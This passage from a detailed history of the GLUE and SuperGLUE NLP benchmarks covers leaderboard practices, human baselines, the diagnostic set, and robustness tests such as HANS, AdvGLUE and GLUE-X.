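This made the ranking a poor guide to which pretraining method was best. The RoBERTa and XLNet teams both responded by publishing two sets of results, one for single models on the development sets and one for their leaderboard entries. For the single models, they reported the median of several runs (five for RoBERTa, ten for XLNet), which reduces the role of luck.

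Entrants also adapted their methods to each task. Besides ranking the sentences in QNLI and rewriting WNLI, the RoBERTa team fine-tuned on MNLI before fine-tuning on RTE, STS-B and MRPC, and Vega's developers copied this step. These methods did not require a single model for all nine tasks. RoBERTa took first place without multi-task training, although most of its top rivals used it.

Wang and colleagues had predicted that separate models for each task would fall behind if they had no pretraining or other outside source of knowledge, and that prediction held up. A model for one task got much more of the tasks' shared knowledge from raw text than from the other eight tasks.

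Vega v1 went furthest in fitting itself to the test. Its developers trained it on its own answers to the test sentences, for CoLA as well as WNLI. Zhong and colleagues describe the CoLA recipe in three steps:

1. They trained a simple language model on CoLA's training sentences and used it to pick out similar sentences from other collections.
2. Vega labelled these sentences. Where a sentence already had a label, they kept it only if Vega agreed.
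3. They fine-tuned Vega on the result, had it label the CoLA test sentences, trained on those labels together with the training set, and repeated the last two operations until the model stopped changing.

Zhong and colleagues describe training a model on its own answers to the test set as common practice in machine translation contests. This can help when the training and test data differ, as they do in WNLI, where the balance of labels changes between the two. A model trained this way can learn the new balance.

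Adapting a model to the test set beforehand still gives a misleading picture of how it would do on new text, because a user who sends in one sentence has no test set for the model to adapt to. Zhong and colleagues also decided task by task whether to use this method, depending on the results. It seems to have helped on WNLI, where Vega had the highest score on the leaderboard, but Vega's CoLA score of 73.8 was lower than those of four other systems.

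### Why researchers chose GLUE

GLUE competed with SentEval and decaNLP. In the SuperGLUE paper, Wang and colleagues, who have a stake in the benchmark, suggest that GLUE succeeded because of its format. They write that its simple classification tasks, with no limits on a model's design or on how much of the model the tasks share, seem "to have been well-suited to recent work".

Of SentEval, decaNLP and GLUE, only GLUE could be used to test GPT and BERT unchanged. SentEval accepted only fixed sentence vectors, which excluded both models because all their parameters are adjusted for each task and they process the two sentences of a pair together. DecaNLP banned task-specific components, and both models use a separate output layer for each task.

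Timing also helped. When OpenAI needed a broad test in the spring of 2018, GLUE was a few weeks old and decaNLP was not yet out. Radford and colleagues call GLUE "recently introduced", so they are very unlikely to have chosen it because it was already widely used.

Google had less freedom in its choice, because Devlin and colleagues wanted a close comparison with GPT and the obvious way to get one was to use the same tests. Microsoft then had to compare MT-DNN with BERT, and Facebook had to compare RoBERTa with BERT and XLNet. After BERT, a group that left out GLUE would have had trouble showing that its model was better. The papers document this chain of comparisons, which probably explains more of GLUE's later popularity than any feature of its design.

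The scoring server made these comparisons easy. Liu and colleagues took all the test results in their main table, including their rivals' results, from the leaderboard on 25 February 2019, so they did not have to rerun anyone's model or wonder whether another group had scored its answers differently. The hidden answers explain less, since GLUE had them for only four of its nine tasks. In the GLUE paper, Wang and colleagues name the lack of a leaderboard as a weakness of decaNLP, though this is again their own view of a competing benchmark.

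Researchers used the single score mostly to announce results, as in the abstracts of the BERT and MT-DNN papers. To choose between two versions of a model, they tended to look at individual tasks. The RoBERTa team compared amounts of training using MNLI, SST-2 and a reading-comprehension test. In *Efficiently and effectively scaling up language model pretraining*, Microsoft's announcement of Turing NLR v5, the charts comparing models of different sizes show only MNLI, which the company calls the most informative task in GLUE.

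The evidence that ready-made code helped GLUE become the default test is mixed. Wang and colleagues published their baseline code and later a newer version called jiant, but the leading entries were not built with either. Google wrote its own code for BERT, and Facebook used its own toolkit, fairseq. MT-DNN was built on Hugging Face's version of BERT, so the most useful free software for entrants was probably the models' code and weights. Jiant may have mattered more to groups that never reached the top of the leaderboard.

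### What the usage data show

All of this evidence comes from a handful of prominent papers. Counts of submissions, downloads or citations over time would better show how widely researchers used GLUE and when they began. The closest figure is the 105 leaderboard systems that Colombo and colleagues ranked in 2022. It shows that many groups took part, but not why they did or how many used other benchmarks.

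The broadest data on how researchers choose datasets come from Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021), in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*. They used Papers With Code, a website that records which papers use which datasets, and analysed 26,691 papers from 133 research areas, such as sentiment analysis or face recognition. For each area they calculated a Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure inequality of income:

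*G* = Σᵢ Σⱼ |*x*ᵢ − *x*ⱼ| / (2*n*² x̄)

Here *x*ᵢ is the number of times papers in the area used dataset *i*, *n* is the number of datasets and x̄ is the average use. They multiplied the result by *n*/(*n* − 1) to correct for small samples. If papers in an area used three datasets 7, 2 and 1 times, the differences add up to 24 (each pair counts twice), *G* is 24 / 60 = 0.4, and the corrected value is 0.6. The corrected value is 0 if papers use all the datasets equally and 1 if every paper uses the same one.

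The median coefficient in 2020 was 0.60, as in this example. After adjusting for the size and age of each area, Koch and colleagues estimate that the coefficient rose by 0.113 between 2015 and 2020, so research was concentrating on fewer datasets. The rise was slower in language processing than elsewhere, and its direction changed in some versions of their analysis. In the median language area, 76% of the datasets had been made for that area, compared with 53% in computer vision.

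Their study describes whole research areas and has no separate result for GLUE. It does weaken the explanation that GLUE simply benefited from a general rush towards a few datasets, because that rush was weakest in GLUE's own field. The method may also miss some of GLUE's influence. A paper that reports a GLUE score uses nine datasets at once, which could make dataset use look more even, even if everyone was using the same benchmark.

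Koch and colleagues also write that researchers gain credibility from good results on a well-known benchmark, so they have a reason to choose one even when a more specific test would suit their question better. The history of the GLUE leaderboard fits this incentive.

### GLUE in other languages

GLUE covers only English, and researchers soon built counterparts for other languages. CLUE, for Chinese, came out in 2020 with nine tasks, and KLUE, for Korean, followed in 2021 with eight. More recent examples are TrGLUE for Turkish and COLE for French, both from 2025, and ltzGLUE for Luxembourgish.

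Translation does not work for every English dataset, although it would have been easier. The clearest case is CoLA, which includes the sentence "Who do you think that will question Seamus first?" The rule against "that" in this position is an English one, so a translator must either write a correct sentence or invent a new mistake. Either way, the label "unacceptable" no longer describes the original error. Film reviews translate better, although the results may not read like anything a native speaker would write.

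CLUE therefore uses text originally written in Chinese, and the KLUE team built all of their datasets from scratch. Both went beyond GLUE's format of one or two sentences and a label by including reading comprehension. KLUE also adds tasks such as working out a sentence's grammatical structure and keeping track of what a customer wants during a conversation. Both kept GLUE's plan of several tasks with one set of rules, but dropped the restriction on format that had made GLUE so easy to enter.

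### GLUE in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use GLUE, but for narrower purposes than in 2019. Some use it to compare small encoders, which are BERT-style models that classify text but do not write it. Others use it to test new ways of fine-tuning, or to check for side effects of model editing, which means changing a fact inside a trained model without retraining it. If GLUE scores drop after an edit, the change has probably damaged the model's other abilities.

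These studies mostly use GLUE to compare methods, rather than to test whether a model understands English. *Efficient Distributed Optimization under Heavy-Tailed Noise*, for example, presents a method for training a model across many computers and tests it partly by fine-tuning RoBERTa on GLUE. RoBERTa is six years older than the best models of 2025, but its age hardly matters here. If the new method trains the same model to higher scores than the old ones do, it is better for that purpose. GLUE suits such experiments because each run is short, the development sets include the answers, and researchers can judge a score against years of published results.

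The scores are not always comparable with those on the old leaderboard. The same paper lists accuracy as the main measure for CoLA, while GLUE uses the Matthews correlation. An accuracy of 75 would be weak, only about five points above the majority-class baseline, but a correlation of 75 would have been among the best on the leaderboard.

MMLU has never been a GLUE task, although some papers from 2026 list it as one, and an average that includes it is not a GLUE score. It is a separate benchmark from 2020, with multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects such as law, medicine and mathematics.

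## Comparing models with people, and the move to SuperGLUE

By early 2019, GLUE scores were rising so fast that researchers needed to know how well people would do on the same tests. Human figures existed for a few of the tasks, but different groups had collected them in different ways. Five linguistics students had judged CoLA sentences, for example, while the RTE organisers had only measured how often their judges agreed. Nangia and Bowman hired crowdworkers to take all nine tests under one procedure. The workers averaged 87.1, which became the human baseline on the GLUE leaderboard. BERT scored 80.5, and the best model of May 2019, a version of Microsoft's MT-DNN that Nangia and Bowman call BigBird, scored 83.9.

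### How the crowdworkers took the tests

The workers came from Hybrid, a platform similar to Mechanical Turk. For each task, a worker read a page of instructions and practised on 20 examples from the development set, five at a time. A "Show" button revealed the correct answers. Workers who got less than 65% right could not go on to the main task. Nangia and Bowman set this threshold low because they could not stop anyone from changing an answer after pressing the button. Practice paid about $7.60 an hour and the main task about $17.

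The instructions had to make sense to people with no training in linguistics. For CoLA, workers judged whether a sentence sounded as if a native English speaker had said it. One example marked "incorrect" was "The problem perceives easily."

Five workers then labelled each of 500 random test examples per task (145 for WNLI), and the majority label counted as the human answer. For STS-B, Nangia and Bowman averaged the five scores. When labels tied, as they did for about 2% of the MNLI examples, they chose the tied label that was more common in the development set. The leaderboard could not score partial test sets, so they sent the answers privately to the GLUE team.

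### Where people led and where they trailed

The table uses GLUE's task scores, which average the two metrics where a task has two:

| Task | People | BERT | BigBird | People's lead over BigBird |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | 66.4 | 60.5 | 65.4 | +1.0 |
| SST-2 | 97.8 | 94.9 | 95.6 | +2.2 |
| MRPC | 83.55 | 87.35 | 89.65 | −6.1 |
| STS-B | 92.65 | 87.05 | 89.25 | +3.4 |
| QQP | 69.95 | 80.7 | 81.15 | −11.2 |
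| MNLI | 92.4 | 86.3 | 87.65 | +4.75 |
| QNLI | 91.2 | 92.7 | 95.8 | −4.6 |
| RTE | 93.6 | 70.1 | 85.1 | +8.5 |
| WNLI | 95.9 | 65.1 | 65.1 | +30.8 |
| **GLUE score** | **87.1** | **80.5** | **83.9** | **+3.2** |

People were ahead on six tasks and behind on MRPC, QQP and QNLI. Their overall lead over BigBird came entirely from WNLI, where both models only matched the majority-class baseline. On the other eight tasks, people and BigBird were about level, averaging 85.9 and 86.2, though the comparison is slightly uneven because the workers were tested on the first release of QNLI and BigBird on its replacement.

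The workers did worst on QQP, whose labels are hard to explain in short instructions. Using the formula that gave the share of duplicates in the QQP test set, their accuracy of 80.4% and F1 of 59.5 mean that the duplicates they correctly identified made up 14.4% of the pairs, compared with 13.8% for BERT. They found about as many duplicates as BERT did, so nearly all of their extra errors were false positives. They were more willing than Quora's labellers to call two questions the same.

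### The examples on which all five workers agreed

Nangia and Bowman wanted to separate two reasons why people might miss an answer. The instructions might not settle the case, or the example might be hard even for someone who knows exactly what the labels mean. BERT had learned the labels from large training sets, so unclear instructions should not affect it. They therefore scored both people and BERT on only those examples where the five workers gave the same answer:

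| | People, all examples | People, unanimous | BERT, all examples | BERT, unanimous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | 66.4 | 83.6 | 60.5 | 69.2 |
| MRPC (accuracy) | 80.8 | 90.2 | 85.4 | 88.9 |
| QQP (accuracy) | 80.4 | 89.4 | 89.3 | 92.5 |
| QNLI | 91.2 | 95.1 | 92.7 | 93.6 |
| WNLI | 95.9 | 97.5 | 65.1 | 59.3 |
| **GLUE score** | **87.1** | **93.7** | **80.5** | **83.5** |

The gap between people and BERT grew from 6.6 points to 10.2. On MRPC and QQP, people gained about nine points of accuracy and BERT only about three, as one would expect if vague instructions had held people back. People overtook BERT on MRPC and QNLI but stayed behind on QQP. *HUME* (2025), a study of human performance on tests for text embeddings, similarly reports that low agreement between people often pointed to a badly designed task.

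The wider gap somewhat overstates people's advantage. Nangia and Bowman selected the examples by whether the workers agreed, and five people who agree are usually right, so the selection was bound to favour people. On WNLI, BERT's 65.1% was the score for always answering "not entailment". Its drop to 59.3% probably means only that a smaller share of the subset's pairs had that label, yet WNLI accounts for more than a fifth of the widening.

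In *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023) note that on some tasks in the experiment, systems scored lower on the unanimous examples than on the full test set. They suggest that the systems had learned quirks of the data. However, only two of BERT's results fell, its WNLI score and its Spearman correlation on STS-B. The Spearman correlation dropped from 86.5 to 82.3, while the Pearson correlation rose from 87.6 to 95.8. If the workers mostly agreed on pairs at the ends of the scale, many pairs in the unanimous set would have almost the same score, and their exact order would be close to arbitrary.

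### BERT with less training data

The workers had seen 20 practice examples per task, while BERT had trained on up to 393,000. To bring the two closer, Nangia and Bowman fine-tuned BERT again on at most 5,000, 1,000 and 500 examples of each task:

| | CoLA | MRPC (accuracy) | QQP (accuracy) | MNLI, matched | GLUE score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, 20 examples | 66.4 | 80.8 | 80.4 | 92.0 | 87.1 |
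| BERT, all examples | 60.5 | 85.4 | 89.3 | 86.7 | 80.5 |
| BERT, 5,000 | 57.6 | 85.4 | 82.2 | 76.4 | 75.8 |
| BERT, 1,000 | 49.0 | 78.5 | 77.8 | 66.5 | 70.7 |
| BERT, 500 | 37.2 | 74.0 | 75.4 | 61.8 | 68.5 |

With 1,000 training examples, BERT scored below people on all nine tasks, including the three on which it had been ahead. Its lead on QQP therefore came from training on Quora's labels, and people might have learned the same distinctions from more examples. Even 500 examples is 25 times the 20 that the workers saw. But these counts leave out the workers' years of speaking English and BERT's pretraining. Nangia and Bowman concluded that future benchmarks should focus on learning from small training sets.

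### What "above human" can mean

Nangia and Bowman call their figure conservative, meaning it probably understates what people can do. The workers were not experts and had little time to learn what each label meant. On CoLA, they scored 4.9 points below the linguistics students.

Taking a majority vote of five workers raised the human score, though, because it cancels out many individual mistakes, so the typical worker did worse than the baseline. Most of the top leaderboard entries also combined the answers of several models, which makes the comparison fairer. The sample size is a larger source of uncertainty. With 500 examples, chance can move an accuracy of 92% by more than two points either way, and by a rough calculation it can move the whole GLUE average by about one point.

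"Above human" on GLUE therefore means a higher score than the majority vote of five briefly trained crowdworkers on a sample of the test. An expert might score higher, and so might the same workers after a day of practice. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a more demanding standard, which compares an AI system with a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least an upper secondary education. These adults would get the same instructions, examples and tools as the system. Nangia and Bowman only wanted to find out how much room for improvement GLUE had left.

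GLUE left very little room for models to improve relative to people. XLNet had passed the human baseline by early July 2019, within about six weeks of the paper that reported it, though it would have fallen short without the new format for WNLI.

### Two claims about the last tasks

After 2019, developers competed to pass people on the individual tasks where they were still ahead. When Microsoft announced Turing NLR v5 in late 2021, it said that the model had reached "human parity" on MNLI and RTE, the last two GLUE tasks where models had not yet done so. On MNLI the model scored 92.5 and people 92.4. The leaderboard results that Zhong and colleagues list show how that average came about:

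| | Turing NLR v5 | People |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI, matched | 92.6 | 92.0 |
| MNLI, mismatched | 92.4 | 92.8 |
| RTE | 94.1 | 93.6 |

The model was ahead on the familiar kinds of text and behind on the unfamiliar ones. A difference of 0.1 points is about 20 answers in the full MNLI test set, but the human figure comes from a small sample and could be off by roughly two points, so "parity" is a fair description. The claim to be first is weaker, because Google's T5 had already scored 92.05 on MNLI, which is also level with people given the uncertainty. Turing was still slightly behind people on SST-2, 97.6 to 97.8.

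Microsoft also published MNLI examples that the model labelled correctly and one of the model's developers got wrong. They are weak evidence of parity, since Microsoft chose them for that outcome and they involve a single person. The "correct" label in MNLI is a majority vote of five people, so one person can disagree with it without having misread anything.

Zhong and colleagues made the other claim, that Vega v1 was the first model to exceed people on SST-2 and WNLI. On SST-2 it scored 97.9, while people scored 97.8. Each review in the workers' sample of 500 counts for 0.2 points, so the 0.1-point lead is equivalent to half a review.

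Their own table contradicts them on WNLI. Vega scored 97.9 and people scored 95.9, but an earlier entry, listed as DeBERT + CLEVER, had already scored 96.6. That entry answered 141 of the 146 questions correctly, two fewer than Vega.

None of the nine systems in that table beat people on every task. Vega scored below people on MNLI and RTE, and Turing scored below them on SST-2 and tied them on WNLI. Still, by 2023, when Declerck and colleagues checked the leaderboard, the human baseline had dropped to 23rd place.

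### SuperGLUE: what its makers kept and changed

All six members of the GLUE team, with Yada Pruksachatkun and Nikita Nangia of New York University, released a harder benchmark called SuperGLUE in May 2019. In the paper, Wang and colleagues argue that GLUE's goals were still far off but that its score could no longer measure progress towards them. They kept what they thought had worked: a public leaderboard with a server that marks the answers, simple formats, and a single score that gives every task equal weight. They also kept the diagnostic set and the two tasks they considered hardest, RTE and the Winograd puzzles. The best models were still almost eight points behind people on RTE.

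The other six tasks are new, and several go beyond GLUE's sentence pairs. For tasks with two metrics, the table shows their average. BERT++ is BERT with extra training on a related dataset for some tasks, the technique Phang and colleagues had used on RTE. The last column gives a later result, from a single DeBERTa model in December 2020.

| Task | What the program does | People | BERT++ | DeBERTa |
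|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | answers a yes-or-no question about a Wikipedia passage | 89.0 | 79.0 | 90.4 |
| CB | decides whether a text commits its writer to a statement inside it | 97.35 | 87.55 | 96.05 |
| COPA | picks the likelier cause or effect of an event from two options | 100.0 | 73.8 | 96.8 |
| MultiRC | marks each proposed answer to a question about a paragraph as true or false | 66.85 | 47.05 | 75.95 |
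| ReCoRD | fills in a missing name in a statement about a news article | 91.5 | 71.65 | 94.3 |
| RTE | decides whether one text entails another | 93.6 | 79.0 | 93.2 |
| WiC | decides whether a word has the same sense in two texts | 80.0 | 69.5 | 76.4 |
| WSC | decides whether a marked pronoun refers to a marked noun | 100.0 | 64.3 | 95.9 |
| **SuperGLUE score** | | **89.8** | **71.5** | **89.9** |

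The new rules on test data closed loopholes that entrants had used on GLUE. Entrants may not use the unlabelled test examples in any way while developing a system, which would have ruled out training Vega on its own answers to the WNLI test. They may not share information between test examples, which rules out ranking QNLI sentences against each other. Each user can submit twice a day, as before, but only six times a month. Entrants must also name and cite the datasets they use, so that their creators get credit.

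SuperGLUE's human scores came from a stricter procedure than GLUE's. For tasks without a published human figure, Wang and colleagues admitted only workers who had done at least as well as the median worker in a practice phase, and paid them about $23.75 an hour. These workers scored 100% on the Winograd puzzles, while Nangia and Bowman's workers had scored 95.9% on the same puzzles in GLUE's sentence-pair format. The difference is some evidence that GLUE's human baseline was conservative, although SuperGLUE's simpler format may also have helped.

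### Choosing tasks by the gap between people and BERT

To find the tasks, the team put out a public call and received about 30 proposals. Most fell away because of licences, complicated formats or scores that were already too high. For the rest, the team measured people and a BERT baseline, and dropped any task where people did badly or BERT came too close to them:

| Rejected task | People | BERT |
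|---|---|---|
| PAWS (do two sentences with nearly the same words mean the same?) | 84% | 91.9% |
| Quora Insincere Questions | 66.7 (F1) | 67.2 (F1) |
| Query Well-Formedness (is a search query a proper question?) | 88.4% | 82.3% |
| GAP (which person does a pronoun refer to?) | 94.9 (F1) | 91.0 (F1) |

The method left models plenty of room to improve on SuperGLUE, but it also means that the opening gap of 18.3 points does not measure how far BERT was behind people in language generally, because the team had dropped the tasks on which BERT matched or beat people. If they had kept PAWS and the insincere questions task, the gap between the same model and the same workers would have been much smaller.

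One conference reviewer of the paper by Wang and colleagues raised the related question of whether the tasks had been chosen for any deeper reason than being "more difficult". Another liked the smaller share of NLI tasks but worried that the less uniform format would put off researchers who liked GLUE for its simplicity. The draft they read had six tasks, and the final version has eight.

### How soon models passed SuperGLUE

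Models trailed people on SuperGLUE for about 20 months. Barnett (2020), in *When will a language model meet or exceed the human baseline*, put that question to forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus in August 2020, and their collective estimate was 11 March 2021. A model reached the baseline on 29 December 2020. *DeBERTa* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2020) reports 89.9 for a single model, against 89.8 for people, and 90.3 for an ensemble that led the leaderboard on 6 January 2021. Google's T5 + Meena had also passed people, with 90.2.

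The single DeBERTa model scored higher than people on three tasks and lower on five. Its overall lead depends on MultiRC, where it was 9.1 points ahead, which added 1.1 points to its average. Declerck and colleagues found MultiRC questions whose official answers contradict each other. For example, one paragraph says that an art collector died at the age of 81. When the question is how old he was, "At the age of 81" and "80 years old" are labeled correct, but "81" is labeled incorrect. Declerck and colleagues suspect that such errors, and perhaps low pay, help explain why people got 18% of the MultiRC answers wrong.

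The samples were again small, with 100 test examples each for BoolQ, CB and COPA. A perfect score on 100 COPA questions is compatible with a true accuracy of about 97%, DeBERTa's score on all 500. Declerck and colleagues conclude that there is no real evidence that the models of the time were superhuman, and that the existing results cannot show that they weren't.

Shavrina and Malykh ranked people first on SuperGLUE by using the geometric mean, but their calculation includes the two diagnostic sets, which do not count towards the official score. On the eight scored tasks alone, the geometric mean is 89.9 for the DeBERTa ensemble and 89.1 for people, so using the geometric mean does not by itself put people first.

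Microsoft wrote in its January 2021 announcement of the result that DeBERTa is "by no means" at the human level of language understanding, because people can take on a new task with little or no demonstration. That month, Bowman said in VentureBeat's *AI models from Microsoft and Google already surpass human performance* that SuperGLUE could measure little further progress and that no successor was on the way.

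According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, tests meant to stay difficult for years now saturate within months. Researchers now compare general models using Arena, where people vote between two models' answers; expert-level exams such as GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam; and multi-step computer tasks such as those in OSWorld.

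## What a high score did and did not show

Two models with the same GLUE score can make very different mistakes, so the GLUE team supplied a diagnostic set of about 1,100 NLI examples, each written to test a particular kind of inference. Entrants had to run their MNLI model on this set. The website showed the results next to the main scores but did not count them in the ranking.

### How the team wrote the diagnostic set

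Wang and colleagues began with a list of linguistic phenomena based roughly on FraCaS, a suite of 346 inference problems from 1996. For each phenomenon, they looked for a suitable sentence in news, Reddit posts, Wikipedia or academic papers and edited it in two ways to make a pair. They changed as little as possible, so the two sentences share most of their words and structure. They labelled each pair twice, once with each sentence as the premise. Some rows that AL Jallad and colleagues reproduce are tagged "Artificial", so Wang's team evidently invented a few sentences too.

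Each example has tags under one or more of four headings. The counts add up to more than 1,100 because many examples belong to several. The last row's inference is invented for illustration:

| Heading | Examples | Sample inference |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical semantics (word meaning) | 368 | "I barely finished" entails "I finished", but "I almost finished" contradicts it |
| Predicate-argument structure (how the parts of a sentence fit together) | 424 | "Jake broke the vase" entails "the vase broke" but not "Jake broke" |
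| Logic (words such as "not", "or", "if" and "all") | 364 | "Some parakeets have two wings" does not entail "My parakeet has two wings" |
| Knowledge (facts and common sense) | 284 | "She was born in Lyon" entails "She was born in France" |

One of the pairs tests double negation:

- "I have never seen a hummingbird not flying."
- "I have never seen ..."

Someone who has watched dozens of hummingbirds, all in flight, can truthfully say the first sentence but not the second, so the label is "neutral" when the first sentence is the premise. When the second is the premise, the label is "entailment", because a person who has never seen a hummingbird has never seen one sitting still.

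The diagnostic set's labels are 42% entailment, 35% neutral and 23% contradiction, so a program that always answers "entailment" gets 42% right. To avoid rewarding this, the team scored the set with *R*₃, a three-label version of the Matthews correlation used for CoLA. On both metrics, a perfect model gets 1 and guessing gets about 0.

### Scores on the diagnostic set

The table gives *R*₃ multiplied by 100:

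| System | GLUE score | Diagnostic set |
|---|---|---|
| Best first baseline, separate model per task | 66.5 | 28 |
| The same design, one model for all tasks | 70.0 | 22 |
| Leading models of mid-2019 | up to 88.4 | 42 |
| DeBERTa (2021) | 90.8 | about 53 |
| People | 87.1 | 80 |

Joint training raised the best baseline's GLUE score but lowered its score on the diagnostic set. Wang and colleagues suspect that the other tasks interfered with what the shared network learned from MNLI.

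In July 2019 the best model already scored higher than people on GLUE, but the leading models scored about half as high as people on the diagnostic set. The human scores came from crowdworkers for GLUE and six language researchers for the diagnostic set, but expertise does not explain the gap. For SuperGLUE, Wang and colleagues merged the diagnostic set's "neutral" and "contradiction" labels and gave a sample to crowdworkers, who scored 77. The stronger of the two BERT models tested scored 38.

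GLUE's makers picked the examples in the diagnostic set by hand, so the mix doesn't show how often each kind of inference occurs in ordinary text. They advised comparing different models on the same category and warned against comparing one model's scores across categories.

### Why models got some inferences backwards

Some of the scores were below zero, which means that the models had learned something and applied it in the wrong direction. The clearest case is downward monotonicity, a term from logic. Three sentences about a squirrel show what it means:

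| Premise | Remove detail | Add detail |
|---|---|---|
| I have a pet squirrel. | "I have a pet" follows | "I have a happy pet squirrel" does not follow |
| I have no pet squirrels. | "I have no pets" does not follow | "I have no happy pet squirrels" follows |
| I have exactly one pet squirrel. | "I have exactly one pet" does not follow | "I have exactly one happy pet squirrel" does not follow |

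In an ordinary statement, replacing a phrase with a more general one keeps the sentence true. Words like "no", "not" and "never" reverse this, so that replacing a phrase with a more specific one keeps the sentence true. Logicians call the first kind of position upward monotone and the second downward monotone. For example, if a meeting time "has not been considered", it also "has not been set", but a time that has not been set may have been considered.

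Wang and colleagues found that models with attention tended to predict entailment when the hypothesis dropped a word from the premise or replaced it with a more general one, even after a negation. The models probably learned this from MNLI, where many entailed hypotheses are vaguer versions of the premise.

The twelve baselines trained on GLUE tasks all scored −3, 8 or 12 on downward monotonicity. So few distinct results suggest that the category has very few examples, and the exact scores mean little. But in 2019 Wang and colleagues listed downward monotonicity and disjunction (sentences with "or") as weaknesses that had persisted as models' GLUE scores rose, although models had improved on double negation.

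### HANS and the word-overlap shortcut

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, tested a similar suspicion with many more examples. They proposed that models trained on MNLI use three shortcuts, each of which treats certain hypotheses as entailed because of their form. They then built HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), a test set in which each shortcut gives the right answer half the time and the wrong answer the other half. This is how BERT did after training on MNLI:

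| Shortcut: the premise entails... | Example where it fails | BERT when the shortcut is right | BERT when it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| any sentence made of its words | "The doctor was paid by the actor" / "The doctor paid the actor" | 95% | 16% |
| any unbroken run of its words | "The doctor near the actor danced" / "The actor danced" | 99% | 4% |
| any complete phrase or clause inside it | "If the artist slept, the actor ran" / "The artist slept" | 98% | 16% |

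Guessing would score 50% on HANS, which has two labels. The three older models in the experiment scored between 1% and 11% on the cases where the shortcuts fail. BERT had 84% accuracy on MNLI itself, but it got none of the simplest of these cases right, in which the subject and object swap places ("The senators mentioned the artist" / "The artist mentioned the senators").

The researchers generated 1,000 examples from each of 30 templates. They chose nouns that could plausibly be the subject or object of every verb, so a model could not reject a hypothesis for being absurd. They used only verbs that occur at least 50 times in MNLI in the relevant constructions. On these examples, 95 crowdworkers averaged 76% correct and three linguists averaged 97%. The crowdworkers did about equally well on entailed pairs (75%) and non-entailed pairs (77%), so they were not using the shortcuts.

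MNLI scores could not have revealed the problem. The training set has 2,158 examples that fit the first shortcut and only 261 that contradict it. If exceptions are equally rare among the 19,643 test pairs, there are about 13, and a model that gets them all wrong loses less than a tenth of a percentage point.

The failure came mainly from the training data. McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 new examples made from the HANS templates, about 8% of the size of MNLI's training set, and BERT's accuracy on HANS rose to 100% in every category. Its MNLI accuracy barely changed, from 84.1% to 84.4%. Because BERT might have memorised the templates, the researchers repeated the training without some of them. BERT learned from other examples to handle sentences that begin with "probably", but it got every passive sentence of the withheld type wrong.

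HANS gives strong evidence that BERT understood sentence structure less well than its MNLI score suggested, but weaker evidence about what such a model could learn.

### AdvGLUE and deliberately altered sentences

In *Adversarial GLUE*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), a different team from the makers of GLUE, tested models' worst-case performance. They applied 14 methods of creating misleading examples to five GLUE tasks (SST-2, QQP, MNLI, QNLI and RTE). Some methods change individual words, such as replacing "foolish" with "fo01ish" or with a synonym. Others rearrange the sentence or add a distraction, such as a random web address or the phrase "and true is true". The team also included examples that people had written to expose weaknesses.

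The automatic methods started from GLUE's development sets and searched for changes that fooled one of three models: BERT, RoBERTa or a RoBERTa ensemble. The team then filtered the results:

1. They kept an example only if it also fooled the other two models.
2. They dropped word-level examples with more than 15% of the words changed. Among sentence-level examples, they kept those closest in meaning to the original.
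3. Five crowdworkers labelled each remaining example. At least four had to agree, and their label had to match the original one.

About 90% of the generated examples failed. The abstract attributes this to changed meanings and confused annotators, but according to the detailed figures, automatic checks removed 60–80% before anyone saw them. Of the rest, 30–40% failed because the workers disagreed and 20–30% because the correct label had changed. The final test set has 4,978 examples.

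| Model | Average on the five GLUE tasks | AdvGLUE |
|---|---|---|
| ELECTRA | 93.16 | 41.69 |
| DeBERTa | 92.67 | 60.86 |
| ALBERT | 91.87 | 59.22 |
| RoBERTa | 91.44 | 50.21 |
| T5 (large version) | 90.39 | 56.82 |
| BERT | 85.76 | 33.68 |

ELECTRA had the highest ordinary GLUE score but came fifth on AdvGLUE. Training meant to make models more robust helped little. FreeLB raised RoBERTa's AdvGLUE average by only 0.3 points, although Wang, Xu and colleagues describe it as particularly helpful. Another method, SMART, raised the average by 3.5 points.

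These scores show that models that scored near or above humans on GLUE could fail on sentences that most people still label correctly. They do not estimate how often a typo or a stray link would mislead a model in practice, because the team had discarded the generated examples that the three target models got right. A model similar to those targets is bound to do badly, and BERT did worse than random guessing on every task.

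### GLUE-X and unfamiliar sources

Testing a model on ordinary text from new sources comes closer to what a user would experience. In *GLUE-X*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) trained models on the usual GLUE data for every task except WNLI, then tested them on 15 other datasets with the same kinds of label. They tested models trained on SST-2's film reviews with reviews from Yelp, Amazon and the Indian shopping site Flipkart, along with longer film reviews from IMDB, and models trained on QNLI's Wikipedia sentences with news articles.

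The best of the 19 models they fine-tuned, ELECTRA-large, dropped from 89.18 on GLUE to 74.62 on the new data. Annotators with English degrees, or doctorates from English-speaking countries, scored 80.14 on samples of 1,000 examples per dataset. (The paper's introduction gives 81.3, and Yang and colleagues call the human results on RTE, MRPC and QQP provisional.)

Yang and colleagues compare their human score of 80.14 with the GLUE human baseline of 87.1, but that baseline includes WNLI. Without WNLI, people averaged 85.9 on GLUE, so their score dropped by about six points, not seven, while the best model's dropped by more than 14.

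| Training task | People on new data | ELECTRA-large on new data |
|---|---|---|
| CoLA | 58.98 | 37.85 |
| SST-2 | 92.36 | 94.67 |
| MRPC | 79.31 | 69.96 |
| STS-B | 80.28 | 81.14 |
| QQP | 78.46 | 77.24 |
| MNLI | 84.13 | 76.94 |
| QNLI | 81.10 | 80.44 |
| RTE | 86.53 | 78.74 |

CoLA accounts for nearly half of the gap between people and ELECTRA. By 2022, models trained to classify sentiment in film reviews had little trouble with reviews of other products.

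Part of the drop on paraphrases comes from differences in labeling, not from unfamiliar text. GLUE-X tests MRPC models on Quora's questions and QQP models on MRPC's news sentences, and it tests both on Twitter data. MRPC and QQP use different standards for "the same meaning", so a model that correctly learned one standard will get some of the other dataset's labels wrong.

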